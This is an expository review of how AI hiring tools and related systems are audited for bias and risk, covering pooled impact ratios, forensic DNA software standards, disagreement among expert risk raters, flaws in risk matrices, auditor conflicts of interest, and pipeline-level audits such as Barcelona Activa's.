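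This comparison is weaker than it looks because the field experiment used résumés designed to be similarly appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Suppose half of all applicants have a 60% chance of rejection by any recruiter and the other half have a 20% chance. The average is 40%, and if everyone faced that average, about 2.6% would be rejected four times in a row. With the two kinds of applicant, about 6.6% would be, even if the recruiters share no information. The researchers acknowledge that they can't measure applicants' quality and that this affects their finding on systemic rejection, though not the one on adverse impact.

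They also ran a simulation to see whether rejected people could succeed by applying elsewhere. In it, 495 models scored the stored results of 939 applicants, and every applicant passed at least 52 models. But people don't apply for every job. When the simulated applicants chose among positions that attracted similar people, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

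### DNA software that met its standard

ASB 018, a US standard for testing forensic DNA software, also allows poor tests. Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to analyse DNA from crime scenes, especially samples that mix several people's DNA. The software estimates how much more probable the evidence is if a suspect contributed to the sample than if someone else did. A laboratory must test the software before using it in real cases, and the standard, first published in 2020, sets out what the tests must cover.

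In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) compared five reports on such tests with the standard. They call the tests audits, though the laboratories were testing software for their own use, and the developers seem to have done some of the work. On a generous reading, all five reports met every requirement. But the standard's main purpose is to establish which kinds of DNA sample the software can handle, so that laboratories don't use it on others. None of the five reports set such limits based on the failures found in testing.

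An analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong number can change the result. In one laboratory's tests, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples. Two other laboratories gave the software the true number, which analysts don't know in a real case, so their tests didn't measure the effect of mistakes in estimating it.

The laboratories also failed to say in advance what result would be acceptable. One found false negative rates of up to 16% and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". The standard allowed this because laboratories only have to "address" accuracy and "consider" wrong estimates of the number of contributors. It doesn't require them to set a threshold or measure how those estimates affect accuracy. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act is stricter on this point because it requires the vendor to define its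 thresholds beforehand.

Weak tests can do harm because courts may rely on the standard. In one federal case, the judge treated the software's compliance with the standard as a reason to admit the evidence.

Only one of the five reports claimed to follow ASB 018, and three were older than the standard. Jin and colleagues also chose the most permissive reading of each unclear requirement. Their study therefore shows what the standard allows, not how often laboratories use that leeway. But if tests from before 2020 already satisfied the standard, it can't have required much change.

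### Which failures a risk assessment would have prevented

The strongest argument for assessing risk before testing is that it helps auditors choose what to measure. An assessor who began with the people at risk would think of someone applying for a particular job and learn that pymetrics built its models for particular roles. Measuring each position separately would then be the obvious choice. Similarly, an assessor who watched forensic analysts at work would want to include their mistakes in the test.

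However, knowing the product isn't enough. The researchers at pymetrics understood their product better than any outside assessor could, and still pooled the results. The forensic laboratories knew that analysts misjudge the number of contributors. A risk assessment would have helped only if someone had required the testers to connect each risk to a measurement.

New York also could have avoided pooling without assessing each tool, by copying US guidelines that had used the individual job as the unit since 1978. Replacing the median cut-off did not require such an assessment either, because a rule can tell auditors to use the employer's real pass mark, whatever it is.

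Bias tests can also fail because data is missing. An assessor could warn that most applicants hadn't stated their race, but couldn't supply the answers. For a tool that reads résumés, the assessor could recommend testing it with invented applicants, whose race the tester chooses. That wouldn't work for pymetrics, because changing the name on a set of game results wouldn't turn them into a different applicant's results.

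A risk assessment also does nothing about employers that decide the law doesn't cover them, or that pay for an audit and hide it, because they could withhold the assessment too.

### What a better prescribed test could repair

A city could fix several of these problems by rewriting its rule to require a separate ratio for each position with enough applicants, forbid scores that the tool didn't produce, and make auditors publish the pass rate of people whose race or sex is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues also want employers to register an audit with the enforcement agency before they use a tool, and want the agency to keep every audit in one public place. Employers then couldn't quietly replace an old report, and the agency could find missing audits without searching hundreds of websites. The agency would still have to investigate employers that never register.

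Only 772 of the 1,746 positions in the pymetrics dataset had enough data on Black applicants to be tested separately. A rule that required only separate ratios by position would therefore leave more than half of the positions unexamined, including most of those at small employers.

One solution is to compare groups within each position before combining the results. In the warehouse and finance example, Group 1 would need 20 more passes in finance to match Group 2's rate, and Group 2 would need 20 more in the warehouse to match Group 1's. Adding up each group's shortfalls gives 20 for both, whereas pooling the positions first gives zero and hides the differences. Chance also produces shortfalls, so the auditor would have to subtract the amount expected from chance alone. This correction matters most for positions with few applicants.

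No version of this test would detect systemic rejection, because each employer sees only its own applicants. A rule could require the vendor to count how many people apply to several of its clients and are rejected by all of them. New York's law couldn't easily require this, because it places duties on employers and the vendors are often outside the city.

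## Whether risk judgements are reliable enough to direct the tests

When a risk assessment determines which tests are run, overrating a risk does less damage than underrating one. If the assessors overrate a risk, the client pays for an unnecessary test, and the result shows that the rating was too high. If they underrate one, nobody tests it, so no result reveals the error. The case for risk-led testing therefore depends on how often assessors rank a serious risk near the bottom. That is hard to measure, but researchers have measured how far assessors agree. If two assessors rank the same risks in different orders, at least one of them is wrong, unless they disagree about values.

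### How far experts agree about harm

The most discouraging results come from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented users with symptoms such as hopelessness or delusions. The psychiatrists scored the severity and likelihood of harm from 1 to 5, along with six aspects of quality. They first spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on other examples.

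The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the responses. It was 0.19 for severity and 0.16 for likelihood, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. If none of the disagreement came from some raters being stricter overall, two psychiatrists would agree on which of two responses was likelier to do harm only about 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because some raters were stricter overall, which doesn't affect how they rank the responses.

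The psychiatrists' scores were also closer together than the correlations suggest. A typical harm score was only about half a point from the average of the three. One psychiatrist's mean scores for severity and likelihood were 4.73 and 4.78 out of 5, which left little variation for the others' scores to correlate with. This closeness is somewhat reassuring for an employer who wants to know whether a product is broadly safe, but not for an assessor who has to rank risks.

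Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed about what matters. One looked first for direct harm, another asked whether the response would lead the person to seek help, and the third put most weight on cultural context. They disagreed more about responses to suicidal users than about responses about attention deficit disorder. By the standard formula, averaging the scores of about 16 such raters would raise the reliability of the likelihood scores to 0.75, which counts as excellent. But Jafari and colleagues argue that an average of incompatible views may not represent anyone's clinical judgement.

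Multiplying severity by likelihood to get expected harm is also a problem, because the psychiatrists hardly distinguished between the two (their scores had a correlation of 0.91). If assessors give a risk the same score for both, the product is that score squared, so a risk that seems twice as bad as another is rated four times as bad.

### Which questions get consistent answers

Assessors agree more when the question is concrete. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), three physicians per case rated specific medical actions on a nine-point scale that combined appropriateness with severity of harm. They agreed on whether an action was appropriate 95.5% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the psychiatrists' correlations because it includes agreement by chance. If 90% of the actions were inappropriate, two people labelling them at random in that proportion would agree 82% of the time. Still,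 a physician can judge a named action more easily than the general harmfulness of a conversation.

*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) reports a similar pattern among three language models that judged medical answers. It measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha for severity ranged from 0.53 to 0.71 for risks with clear verbal signs, such as a stated dose. It fell to 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-alert medication, both of which require clinical judgement. Language models may overlook the same problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between people would be.

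People can also find it easier to name a harm than to explain it. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), researchers classified 1,331 incidents in which AI affected children and checked their agreement on 150 of them. Agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed and whether the incident was a worst case. The weaker agreement on how systems failed matters because testers need to know the cause of a harm to design a test for it.

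In the security study by Huang and colleagues, most disagreements between the two assessors were about defences that a project's documents described but that had no separate file to inspect. Their agreement was between 0.58 and 0.73 on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, depending on how heavily the measure penalised large differences. This is much higher than the psychiatrists' agreement, but the assessors were scoring evidence of defences rather than predicting harm.

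Even putting a system into a legal category can be difficult. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, gave 78 employees of a large company an online questionnaire that sorts AI systems by the EU AI Act's risk levels. Of the 67 who used the final version on their own, 21 reported trouble with particular questions. In an earlier round with 11 people, some considered how others might misuse their system when asked about its intended purpose, and this often led to the wrong category.

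Although none of these people were assessing hiring tools, the pattern fits the earlier distinction between fact-finding and ranking. Two assessors who watch the same recruiters should agree on whether the recruiters look past the first page of results, but they are much less likely to agree on whether wrongful rejection should be scored 3 or 4.

### Experts' rankings of many risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks from AI in general. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. After three rounds, the experts still differed sharply about the chance of catastrophe.

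They also rated how vulnerable different groups, such as AI users or infrastructure providers, were to each risk. They reached consensus on 81% of the pairings of group and risk with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". If product assessors behave similarly, they'll agree that the most obvious risk deserves a test but disagree about the risks in the middle of the list, where a limited budget means they have to choose which to test.

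The ranking also depended on how the researchers asked. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 20th out of 24 when experts rated the severity of risks in their own field, but 8th when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. The survey covered harm to society over five years, so a single product might be easier to judge. The experts may also be more worried than most, because some had volunteered.

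Assessors who agree on a risk ranking can still be wrong, and one way to check is to compare the ranking with recorded incidents. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) does this for a well-known list of security risks in software built on language models. It compares a ranking based on about 29 practitioners' importance scores for the candidate risks with one based on 6,639 incident reports, which three language models had sorted into categories. Agreement between the two rankings was weak, at about 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance, and the margin of error included 0.

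The experts may still be right, because public databases contain only what people notice and report, and frequent incidents aren't necessarily the most harmful. The sorting was also unreliable for some risks. In the worst category, only 13% of the reports belonged there. Lambros and Wilson help lead the project that publishes the list, and the list's 2026 edition gives the experts' votes three times the weight of the incident data. A vendor could run a similar check on its own product by filing its risk ranking before launch and comparing it with complaints a year later.

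### How a scoring grid can reverse two risks

Assessors who agree on every estimate can still rank risks in the wrong order if they convert the estimates into scores. Many use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Suppose a likelihood under 10% scores 1, 10% to 50% scores 2, and anything higher scores 3. Harm to fewer than 100 people scores 1, 100 to 1,000 people scores 2, and more than 1,000 scores 3. The assessors want to rank two faults that could make a system wrongly reject applicants, so they multiply each fault's likelihood score by its severity score.

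| Fault | Chance | People harmed | Matrix score | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty software update | 9% | 100,000 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 9,000 |
| Misread file format | 11% | 150 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 16.5 |

The matrix ranks the file format first, although its expected harm is about 545 times smaller. The chances of 9% and 11% fall on either side of a boundary, so a two-point difference doubles the score. The top band for harm has no upper limit, so harm to 100,000 people scores the same as harm to 1,001.

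*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that matrices can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and that they can do worse than random choice when the severe harms are also the unlikely ones. This is common in AI audits, where an assessor may have to compare a rare data leak affecting everyone with frequent errors affecting a few people each.

Severity bands can be wide. The fourth level of Saeri and colleagues' scale, "severe", covers physical harm from about 100 casualties up to 1 million deaths. Averages on such a scale can also hide how likely the worst outcomes are. Experts gave dangerous AI capabilities and false information nearly the same average severity (3.49 and 3.44 out of 5), but they put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for the first and 12.8% for the second.

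One of Cox's proposed design rules for matrices is that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom category, though risks in the middle can still be ranked in the wrong order. Another option is to make each band ten times as wide as the one below and add the scores. If a likelihood of 1% to 10% scores 1 and 10% to 100% scores 2, while affecting 100 to 1,000 people scores 1 and each further factor of ten adds a point, the faulty update scores 5 and the file format scores 3. A risk with a lower total can still be larger, but by no more than a factor of ten.

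The simplest remedy is to drop the scores and multiply the estimates themselves, giving a range for each. A matrix is then useful only for presenting the results. But multiplying doesn't make a guess more accurate, so a vendor that has no idea whether a fault would harm 150 people or 100,000 should find out before ranking the fault.

### Tools that help people anticipate harms

A risk that nobody lists doesn't get a score. Researchers have built several tools to help people list more risks, and *RiskLens* (2026) describes three of them. AHA! uses a language model to write examples of how a system's failures could harm different people. ExploreGen suggests possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the EU AI Act's risk levels. Farsight shows developers reports of past incidents that resemble what they are building.

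Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea with a comparison group in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025). A language model simulated people using health products, such as a stress monitor, and turned each simulation into a five-sentence story. People who read the stories named harms spread fairly evenly over 17 types. Among people who hadn't read them, 79.1% of the answers concerned privacy or well-being, two types that would have made up about 12% if the answers had been spread evenly.

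This is good evidence that people think of the same few harms without help, but weaker evidence that stories improve a risk assessment. The stories illustrated harms as well as benefits, so readers may have repeated what they had just read. Zhao and colleagues also measured how varied the harms were, not whether they would happen or how serious they would be. A longer list of harms with no better ranking could even make it harder to choose tests.

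*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that people who already care about responsible AI are more likely to volunteer to test these tools, and that earlier studies didn't control for this. A developer who has to fill in a risk form before a launch may put in less effort than a volunteer.

### What New York's auditors say about discretion

Assessors may also have reasons to favour one answer. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 experts and practitioners involved in bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144. The interviewees described a lot of discretion, even though the law prescribes the measure.

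One auditor said that the city's guidance hardly covered sampling, and that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Picking rows this way would be discrimination-hacking, even though the measure is fixed. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the rules forbid it. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women because about half of Americans are.

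Access was difficult because the law places duties on employers, while vendors often hold the data. Vendors worried about trade secrets and sensitive information, and confidentiality agreements sometimes kept the data from the auditor. Some clients shared everything only after the first results showed a problem. Others said after bad results that they must have sent the wrong data.

The interviewees also disagreed about how close an auditor should be to a client. Many had audited companies they already worked with. Some sold advice on reducing bias along with the audit, and two said advisory work paid better. Others thought an auditor shouldn't give advice, and two pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. But one interviewee said working closely with clients had improved their data and therefore the audit.

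These are auditors' own accounts, and some who had published audits declined to take part, so the interviews can't show how common these practices are. They do show that auditors have discretion even when the measure is prescribed. Assessors have more discretion in a risk-led assessment, because they also choose the harms, groups and measures.

### Setting the scope with a paying client

A client that pays for an assessment and must approve its scope can influence which risks get tested. It also controls access to its staff, and Hasan and colleagues warn that assessors may miss serious risks if a company's departments don't cooperate. The arrangement still makes sense for a client that wants to find its product's faults.

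Unreliable ratings make it hard to detect undue influence. Suppose three risks have scores of 4 × 3 = 12, 3 × 3 = 9 and 4 × 2 = 8, and the budget covers tests of only the top two. If the assessor lowers the likelihood of the second risk from 3 to 2, its score falls to 6 and it goes untested. Honest experts often differ by a point, so an outsider can't tell whether the 2 reflects the assessor's judgement or the client's wishes, and the assessor may not know either.

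An audit for the public doesn't automatically avoid this. Cen and Alur reserve the term "third-party auditor" for people the audited organisation hasn't hired, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. Most auditors paid by employers or vendors would not qualify. They also note that the EU's Digital Services Act bars a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. That limit still allows an auditor to depend on one client for most of a decade.

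The best evidence that payment matters comes from outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limits, and the plants then polluted less.

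An AI regulator could copy this for bias tests, because someone else can repeat a count of wrongful rejections. Severity ratings are harder to recheck because there is no correct rating to compare them with. Paying assessors from a central fund would remove one reason for them to skew their ratings, but they would still have honest disagreements.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

**Outside participants.** Applicants and other outsiders can suggest risks that the client would rather ignore. In the main *WeAudit* study, Deng and colleagues had 45 people spend three weeks looking for biases in an image generator, then showed their reports to ten industry practitioners, who thought they could act on them. This study and the Twitter contest are fair evidence that outsiders can identify additional risks. Participants in the study of AI agents rarely agreed on priorities, so there is little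 sign that outsiders can rank the risks.

Hasan and colleagues recommend that different people handle the data and run the tests, but they give no evidence that this works. It should protect the data, since a person who hasn't seen the results can't remove cases to improve them. But it does nothing about a risk that the assessors have already left out of the test plan.

If assessors publish a reason for each rating and each rejected test, outsiders can dispute them. The psychiatrists' disagreements were much easier to understand once each had explained what they were looking for. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that reasons should refer to evidence that others can inspect. For example, an assessor could write "We gave this a likelihood of 2 because recruiters reinstated 40 of 100 rejected applicants" rather than "we consider this unlikely". However, none of these researchers tested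 whether publishing reasons changes the ratings, and a skilled consultant can write a plausible reason for almost any score.

**A minimum set of prescribed tests** protects applicants even if the risk assessment is poor or dishonest, but only against the harms the rule-maker included. It has the most direct support of the four, because New York's audits revealed low impact ratios, and employers published some of them. Several of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed also wanted a mandatory standard measure, provided it suited the purpose.

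Assessors could also spend a small part of the testing budget on risks chosen at random from the bottom of the list. If they tested 20 low-ranked risks across several products and found serious harm in five, clients would know that the rankings often missed serious risks. Neither the assessor nor the client could influence which of the listed risks were chosen, but the selection would miss any risk left off the list.

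### An experiment that would settle the point

Researchers could compare the methods directly by planting faults in copies of a hiring tool. One copy might penalise career breaks, another might push one group off the first page of results, and a third might be unfair only for certain jobs. They would randomly assign audit teams to start with a risk assessment, a prescribed test or a wide search, and give every team the same budget. They would score each team on the faults it found, weighting each fault by the number of applicants it harmed and deducting points for false alarms.

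Suppose risk-led teams found 55% of the faults on average and teams using prescribed tests found 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points among teams using the same method. About 28 teams per method would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To study conflicts of interest as well, the researchers could tell half the teams that the client would decide whether to hire them again.

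A smaller study could test reliability first by having two teams independently assess the same tool and each choose three tests from the same list of ten. If they chose at random, they would share 0.9 tests on average. If real teams shared only slightly more than that, the choice of tests would depend mostly on which team the client hired. If they usually shared two or three, disagreements over scores would matter much less than the psychiatrists' results suggest.

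The hardest part would be choosing the faults. If the researchers planted only gaps between men and women, the prescribed test would do better, and if they planted only faults that depend on how recruiters use the tool, the risk assessment would. They could reduce this problem by drawing the faults at random from records of real incidents, but those records leave out harms nobody has noticed.

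## Whether to test the model or the whole decision process

Even a reliable risk ranking can lead to the wrong test. In hiring, for example, a risk assessor asks whether qualified applicants will lose their chance of a job. That depends on the employer's advertisement, the software, the recruiters and the interviewers, but a bias test usually measures only the software. If most of the harm arises elsewhere, testers can do everything correctly and still learn little about the risk that prompted the test.

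### A disparity that neither stage shows

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs. The ranking tool passes some of them, and recruiters then choose whom to interview.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool passes | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Recruiters choose | 200 of 500 (40%) | 144 of 450 (32%) | 0.80 |
| Whole process | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 144 of 1,000 (14.4%) | 0.72 |

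The whole process has a ratio below 0.8, although neither stage does on its own. If both groups had the same chance of an interview, a gap this large would occur about once in 1,000 times.

The ratios multiply (0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72) because the overall selection rate is the tool's pass rate times the recruiters' selection rate among the candidates it passes. Three stages with ratios of 0.9 would give about 0.73. Two stages with equal ratios would each need about 0.89 to reach 0.8 overall.

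*Fair Pipelines* (Bower et al., 2017) proves that qualified applicants' chances multiply across stages in the same way, provided the tester judges both stages by who is qualified for the job. Someone testing only the first stage may use a different standard. Suppose 100 people in each group could do the job, but only 90 in Group 1 and 60 in Group 2 have résumés that make this clear. The first-stage tool passes 90% of the people with clear résumés and nobody else. A tester who counts only people with clear résumés as qualified finds a false negative rate of 10% in both groups. But the tool has passed 81 of the 100 capable people in Group 1 and 54 of the 100 in Group 2, a ratio of 0.67.

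A later stage can also cancel out the bias of an earlier one. In an example from Bower and colleagues, 90 people from a majority and 10 from a minority apply for two jobs. The first stage gives minority applicants three times the majority's chance of an interview, so they get 5 of the 20 interviews. If the interviewers then favour the majority by the same factor, the minority gets an average of 0.2 of the two jobs, or 10%, which matches its share of the applicants. A test of either stage alone would suggest a large bias.

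Recruiters sometimes reduce a tool's bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching by hand, AI matching, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation led to fairer results. Testing only the AI in a process like that would overstate the disparity that candidates face.

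Multiplying ratios doesn't capture every problem. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) proves that even two stages can produce unlimited unfairness between similar people when the later decision depends on who else is left. For example, a company might be equally likely to hire two equally able people but always put one of them on a team with a star performer. If it later promotes the best performer on each team, only the other person has a chance of promotion. The hiring and promotion rules can each look fair when tested separately.

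### Why testers still choose the model

A tester with access to a model can change the name on a résumé, keep everything else the same and repeat the comparison later. Tests on recruiters are harder to repeat because recruiters get tired, notice repeated résumés and may behave better when watched. Testing the model also takes little labor. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System*, language models write the résumés, and a program ranks them, calculates the fairness measures and produces the audit report. Nobody has to collect data on real applicants' race or wait months for hiring decisions.

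Sample size is another reason to test the model, because few people reach the last stage of the whole process. If an employer hires 20 of 1,000 applicants from Group 1 and 14 of 1,000 from Group 2, the ratio of their hiring rates is 0.70, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 30% of the time. At the same rates, the employer would need around 3,600 applicants per group for the gap to be statistically significant. A tester can generate that many résumés for a model in a day.

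These are good reasons to test models, but the results don't show how well the whole decision process works. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) review 40 works on AI recruitment and argue that evaluation has to cover more as the system does more. A system that judges one résumé accurately may still fail to find the right people in a search, and an employer may still hire unfairly from a good ranked list.

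Researchers most often measure the model itself. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical principles, such as fairness and privacy, from 257 papers. Of these, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% its output, 25.4% how people interact with the output, and 16.2% the data. The shares overlap because one measure can cover several parts. Among fairness measures, 87.5% assess the model or its output.

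*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites the 57.3% and adds that only 3% of the measures cover the full system. The 3% is consistent with the original study, in which 10.7% of the 205 measures of harm to society at large cover the full system. That is about 22 measures, or 2.8% of all 791. Fifteen full-system measures concern sustainability, such as total energy use, and don't help someone testing a hiring process. Davis and Moon also worked on the original study, so their review isn't independent support for it.

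The percentages are shares of the measures that researchers proposed or used in papers up to 2023, and don't show how often auditors use each one. A more direct criticism is that Rismani and colleagues found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one component to a harm users experienced. Only 26.9% of the measures came with a criterion for interpreting the result.

### Who explores risks and who measures them

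Davis and colleagues looked for audits that examine more than the model. They drew on aviation, where auditors routinely check how parts of an aircraft work together. They cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people after Boeing changed the control software without adequate review and pilots had not been trained to handle its errors.

The reviewers began with 4,259 documents, including 1,443 duplicates, and kept 58. These examine how the parts of an AI system fit together, how the system fits its surroundings, or how several AI systems interact. Nearly two-thirds (65.5%) propose or outline a method rather than apply an existing one, so there is still little evidence about which methods work. Seven concern hiring. Some end up evaluating the model instead of the wider system. One claims to audit systems for recognising melanoma, a skin cancer, but reports only measures of the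 model's performance.

The review separates two tasks that people often call risk assessment:

- **Risk exploration** means finding out where things could go wrong once people use the system. Developers, users and many others can contribute, usually by answering open questions.
- **Risk determination** means establishing whether a suspected risk occurs, how common it is and how severe. This usually falls to developers, who have technical access, or to experts in the field, who can judge what result is acceptable.

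Exploration corresponds to the listing of harms in Hasan and colleagues' method. Determination covers both the technical tests and the final rating.

The handover from risk assessment to technical testing can fail because the people who know about a risk often can't measure it. A recruiter might mention that she skips candidates whose model-written summary refers to a career break. A developer with access only to the model can count how often its summaries mention a career break, but not how often recruiters reject candidates because of that mention, so the test would accurately measure only part of the risk.

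The problem is worse when one company builds a product on another's general-purpose model. The model's provider usually tests the model, and the second company tests its product, often without being able to see inside the model. Davis and colleagues rarely found the two companies working together to trace risks between the model and the product. Only about a quarter of the documents discuss involving outside vendors.

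The handover goes better when both groups look at the same cases. In one radiology audit in the review, a radiologist and a data scientist were supposed to sit together and read every case in which the AI had failed. A recruiter and a developer could do the same with wrongly rejected résumés.

### An audit of Barcelona's employment agency

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to follow a hiring process from end to end. It studies Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, whose analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue and send shortlists to employers. The data cover September 2017 to September 2022 and contain about 497,000 entries, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. Galdón-Clavell works for the audit firm Eticas and recommends continuous evaluation, a service that such firms could sell.

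| Stage | Who acts | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy arrives | Employer | The agency has no documented check for discriminatory requirements |
| 2. Agency assigns an analyst | Agency | Nobody compares one analyst's decisions with another's |
| 3. Analyst chooses search terms | Analyst | The agency keeps no record of them |
| 4. Platform searches | TalentClue | Analysts can filter by sex and age, and the vendor keeps the matching method secret |
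| 5. Platform returns profiles | TalentClue | Women's matches had a minimum salary €1,147 lower on average, and no record exists of the profiles left out |
| 6. Analyst makes a shortlist | Analyst | Women had low impact ratios for some kinds of job |
| 7. Employer chooses | Employer | Women were 49.8% of recorded hires, but the agency doesn't collect outcomes systematically |

The audit could only describe the risks at the first four stages, because the agency had no data with which to measure disparities there.

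Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The disparities appeared when Galdón-Clavell split the shortlisting data by type of job.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
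| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women aged 46 to 55 also fell just below the four-fifths threshold, with 10.4% shortlisted against 13.3% of men.

The salary gap at the matching stage persisted within 15 of 20 sectors and was significant in 12, so women's choice of sector can't fully explain it. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the people matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted, so a matched woman was a little less than half as likely as a matched man to be shortlisted. Women's share also fell significantly in three other sectors, and rose in healthcare.

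Some of the gap may have arisen because analysts avoided candidates who seemed overqualified, which would have disadvantaged women even if the analysts didn't intend it. Analysts shortlisted people with more than a high-school education about 40% less often than high-school graduates. Women made up 58% to 62% of several highly educated groups but only 37% of people with a secondary certificate.

Other groups did worse, but the evidence for this is weaker. Analysts shortlisted 10.27% of Spanish candidates, 5.80% of those from other EU countries and 6.48% of those from outside the EU, but the audit couldn't account for language skills. They shortlisted 3.51% of non-binary candidates, against 11.89% of men, but there were only 285 non-binary entries. The agency sent no non-binary candidate's profile to an employer, but it forwarded few profiles from any group. At the 0.518% rate for Spanish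 candidates, a group of 285 would have none forwarded about 23% of the time by chance.

The data also contain nothing about skills or experience, so the audit couldn't compare equally qualified people. One person can appear in many entries, so the significance tests overstate the certainty of the results if they treat every entry as independent. The paper reports that 24% of records don't list a gender, but its counts of more than 240,000 entries each for men and women would leave at most about 3% without one.

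### What a test of the platform would have missed

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the model alone would have found no problem. The study doesn't show this directly, because nobody tested TalentClue by itself. The "model-only" result compares registered and hired candidates, so it also reflects what analysts and employers did. Several of the hidden disparities appeared only after splitting the data, so pooling the data explains part of the contrast.

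Testing TalentClue might have shown whether it ranked a woman's profile below a man's otherwise identical one, but it couldn't have shown which search terms the analysts used, whether they filtered by sex or age, or why women's share fell between the search results and the shortlist.

It would also have missed the absence of people aged 55 and over, who made up 15.6% of the city's labour force but had no entries. They may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records. A tester who invents profiles can include any age, so wouldn't notice that a group was missing. Even a bias test on the agency's real data would have skipped them, since a group with no applicants has no selection rate. An assessor who began by listing the people at risk would have had a reason to ask why older people were missing.

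### Who is responsible for the combined gap

In the two-stage example, the vendor can cite its ratio of 0.90 and the employer can cite its recruiters' ratio of 0.80, and both figures are correct. One way to divide responsibility is to ask what would happen if each stage treated the groups equally.

| Change | Group 2 applicants interviewed | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 144 | |
| Tool passes 50% of both groups | 160 | 16 |
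| Recruiters choose 40% of both groups | 180 | 36 |
| Both | 200 | 56 |

The separate increases add up to 52, so the last four interviews depend on both changes and belong to neither party alone.

The division also assumes that the recruiters caused the gap at their stage. Suppose they looked at all 500 people the tool passed from Group 1, but at only 360 of the 450 from Group 2, because the tool had put the other 90 on later pages. They chose 200 of the 500 and 144 of the 360, which is 40% of the people they saw from each group, so the whole gap at their stage came from the order of the list. Zhao and Wei argue more generally that a person nobody saw should count as missing from the next stage's data, not as rejected.

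The employer should have to measure the combined ratio, since it makes the final choice and is the only party that can see every stage. The main rules don't clearly require this. New York City's bias audit covers only the tool's output, and Article 9 of the EU's AI Act covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce. But the vendor could at least tell the employer that, with a ratio of 0.90 at the first stage, the recruiters' stage needs a ratio of 0.89 or higher to keep the combined ratio at 0.8.

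An employer can't investigate a gap without the vendor's help, as Barcelona Activa found. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies make access to documentation, test results and data a condition of buying a system. Private employers could put the same condition in their contracts.

### Placing tests at the handovers

A risk assessor can draw the process as a series of handovers, marking where applicants can drop out and where one party passes information to another. The ranked list of harms then helps decide which handovers to test. The ranking tool has three obvious places to test.

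**From the applicant to the model.** The same information can produce different results when it reaches the model in a different form. Zhao and Wei describe a study in which two commercial personality-prediction tools gave materially different results when researchers varied factors such as the file format or the source of the text. A tester could submit each résumé in several formats and check whether the score changes. This check matters most if some groups tend to use formats that the tool reads badly.

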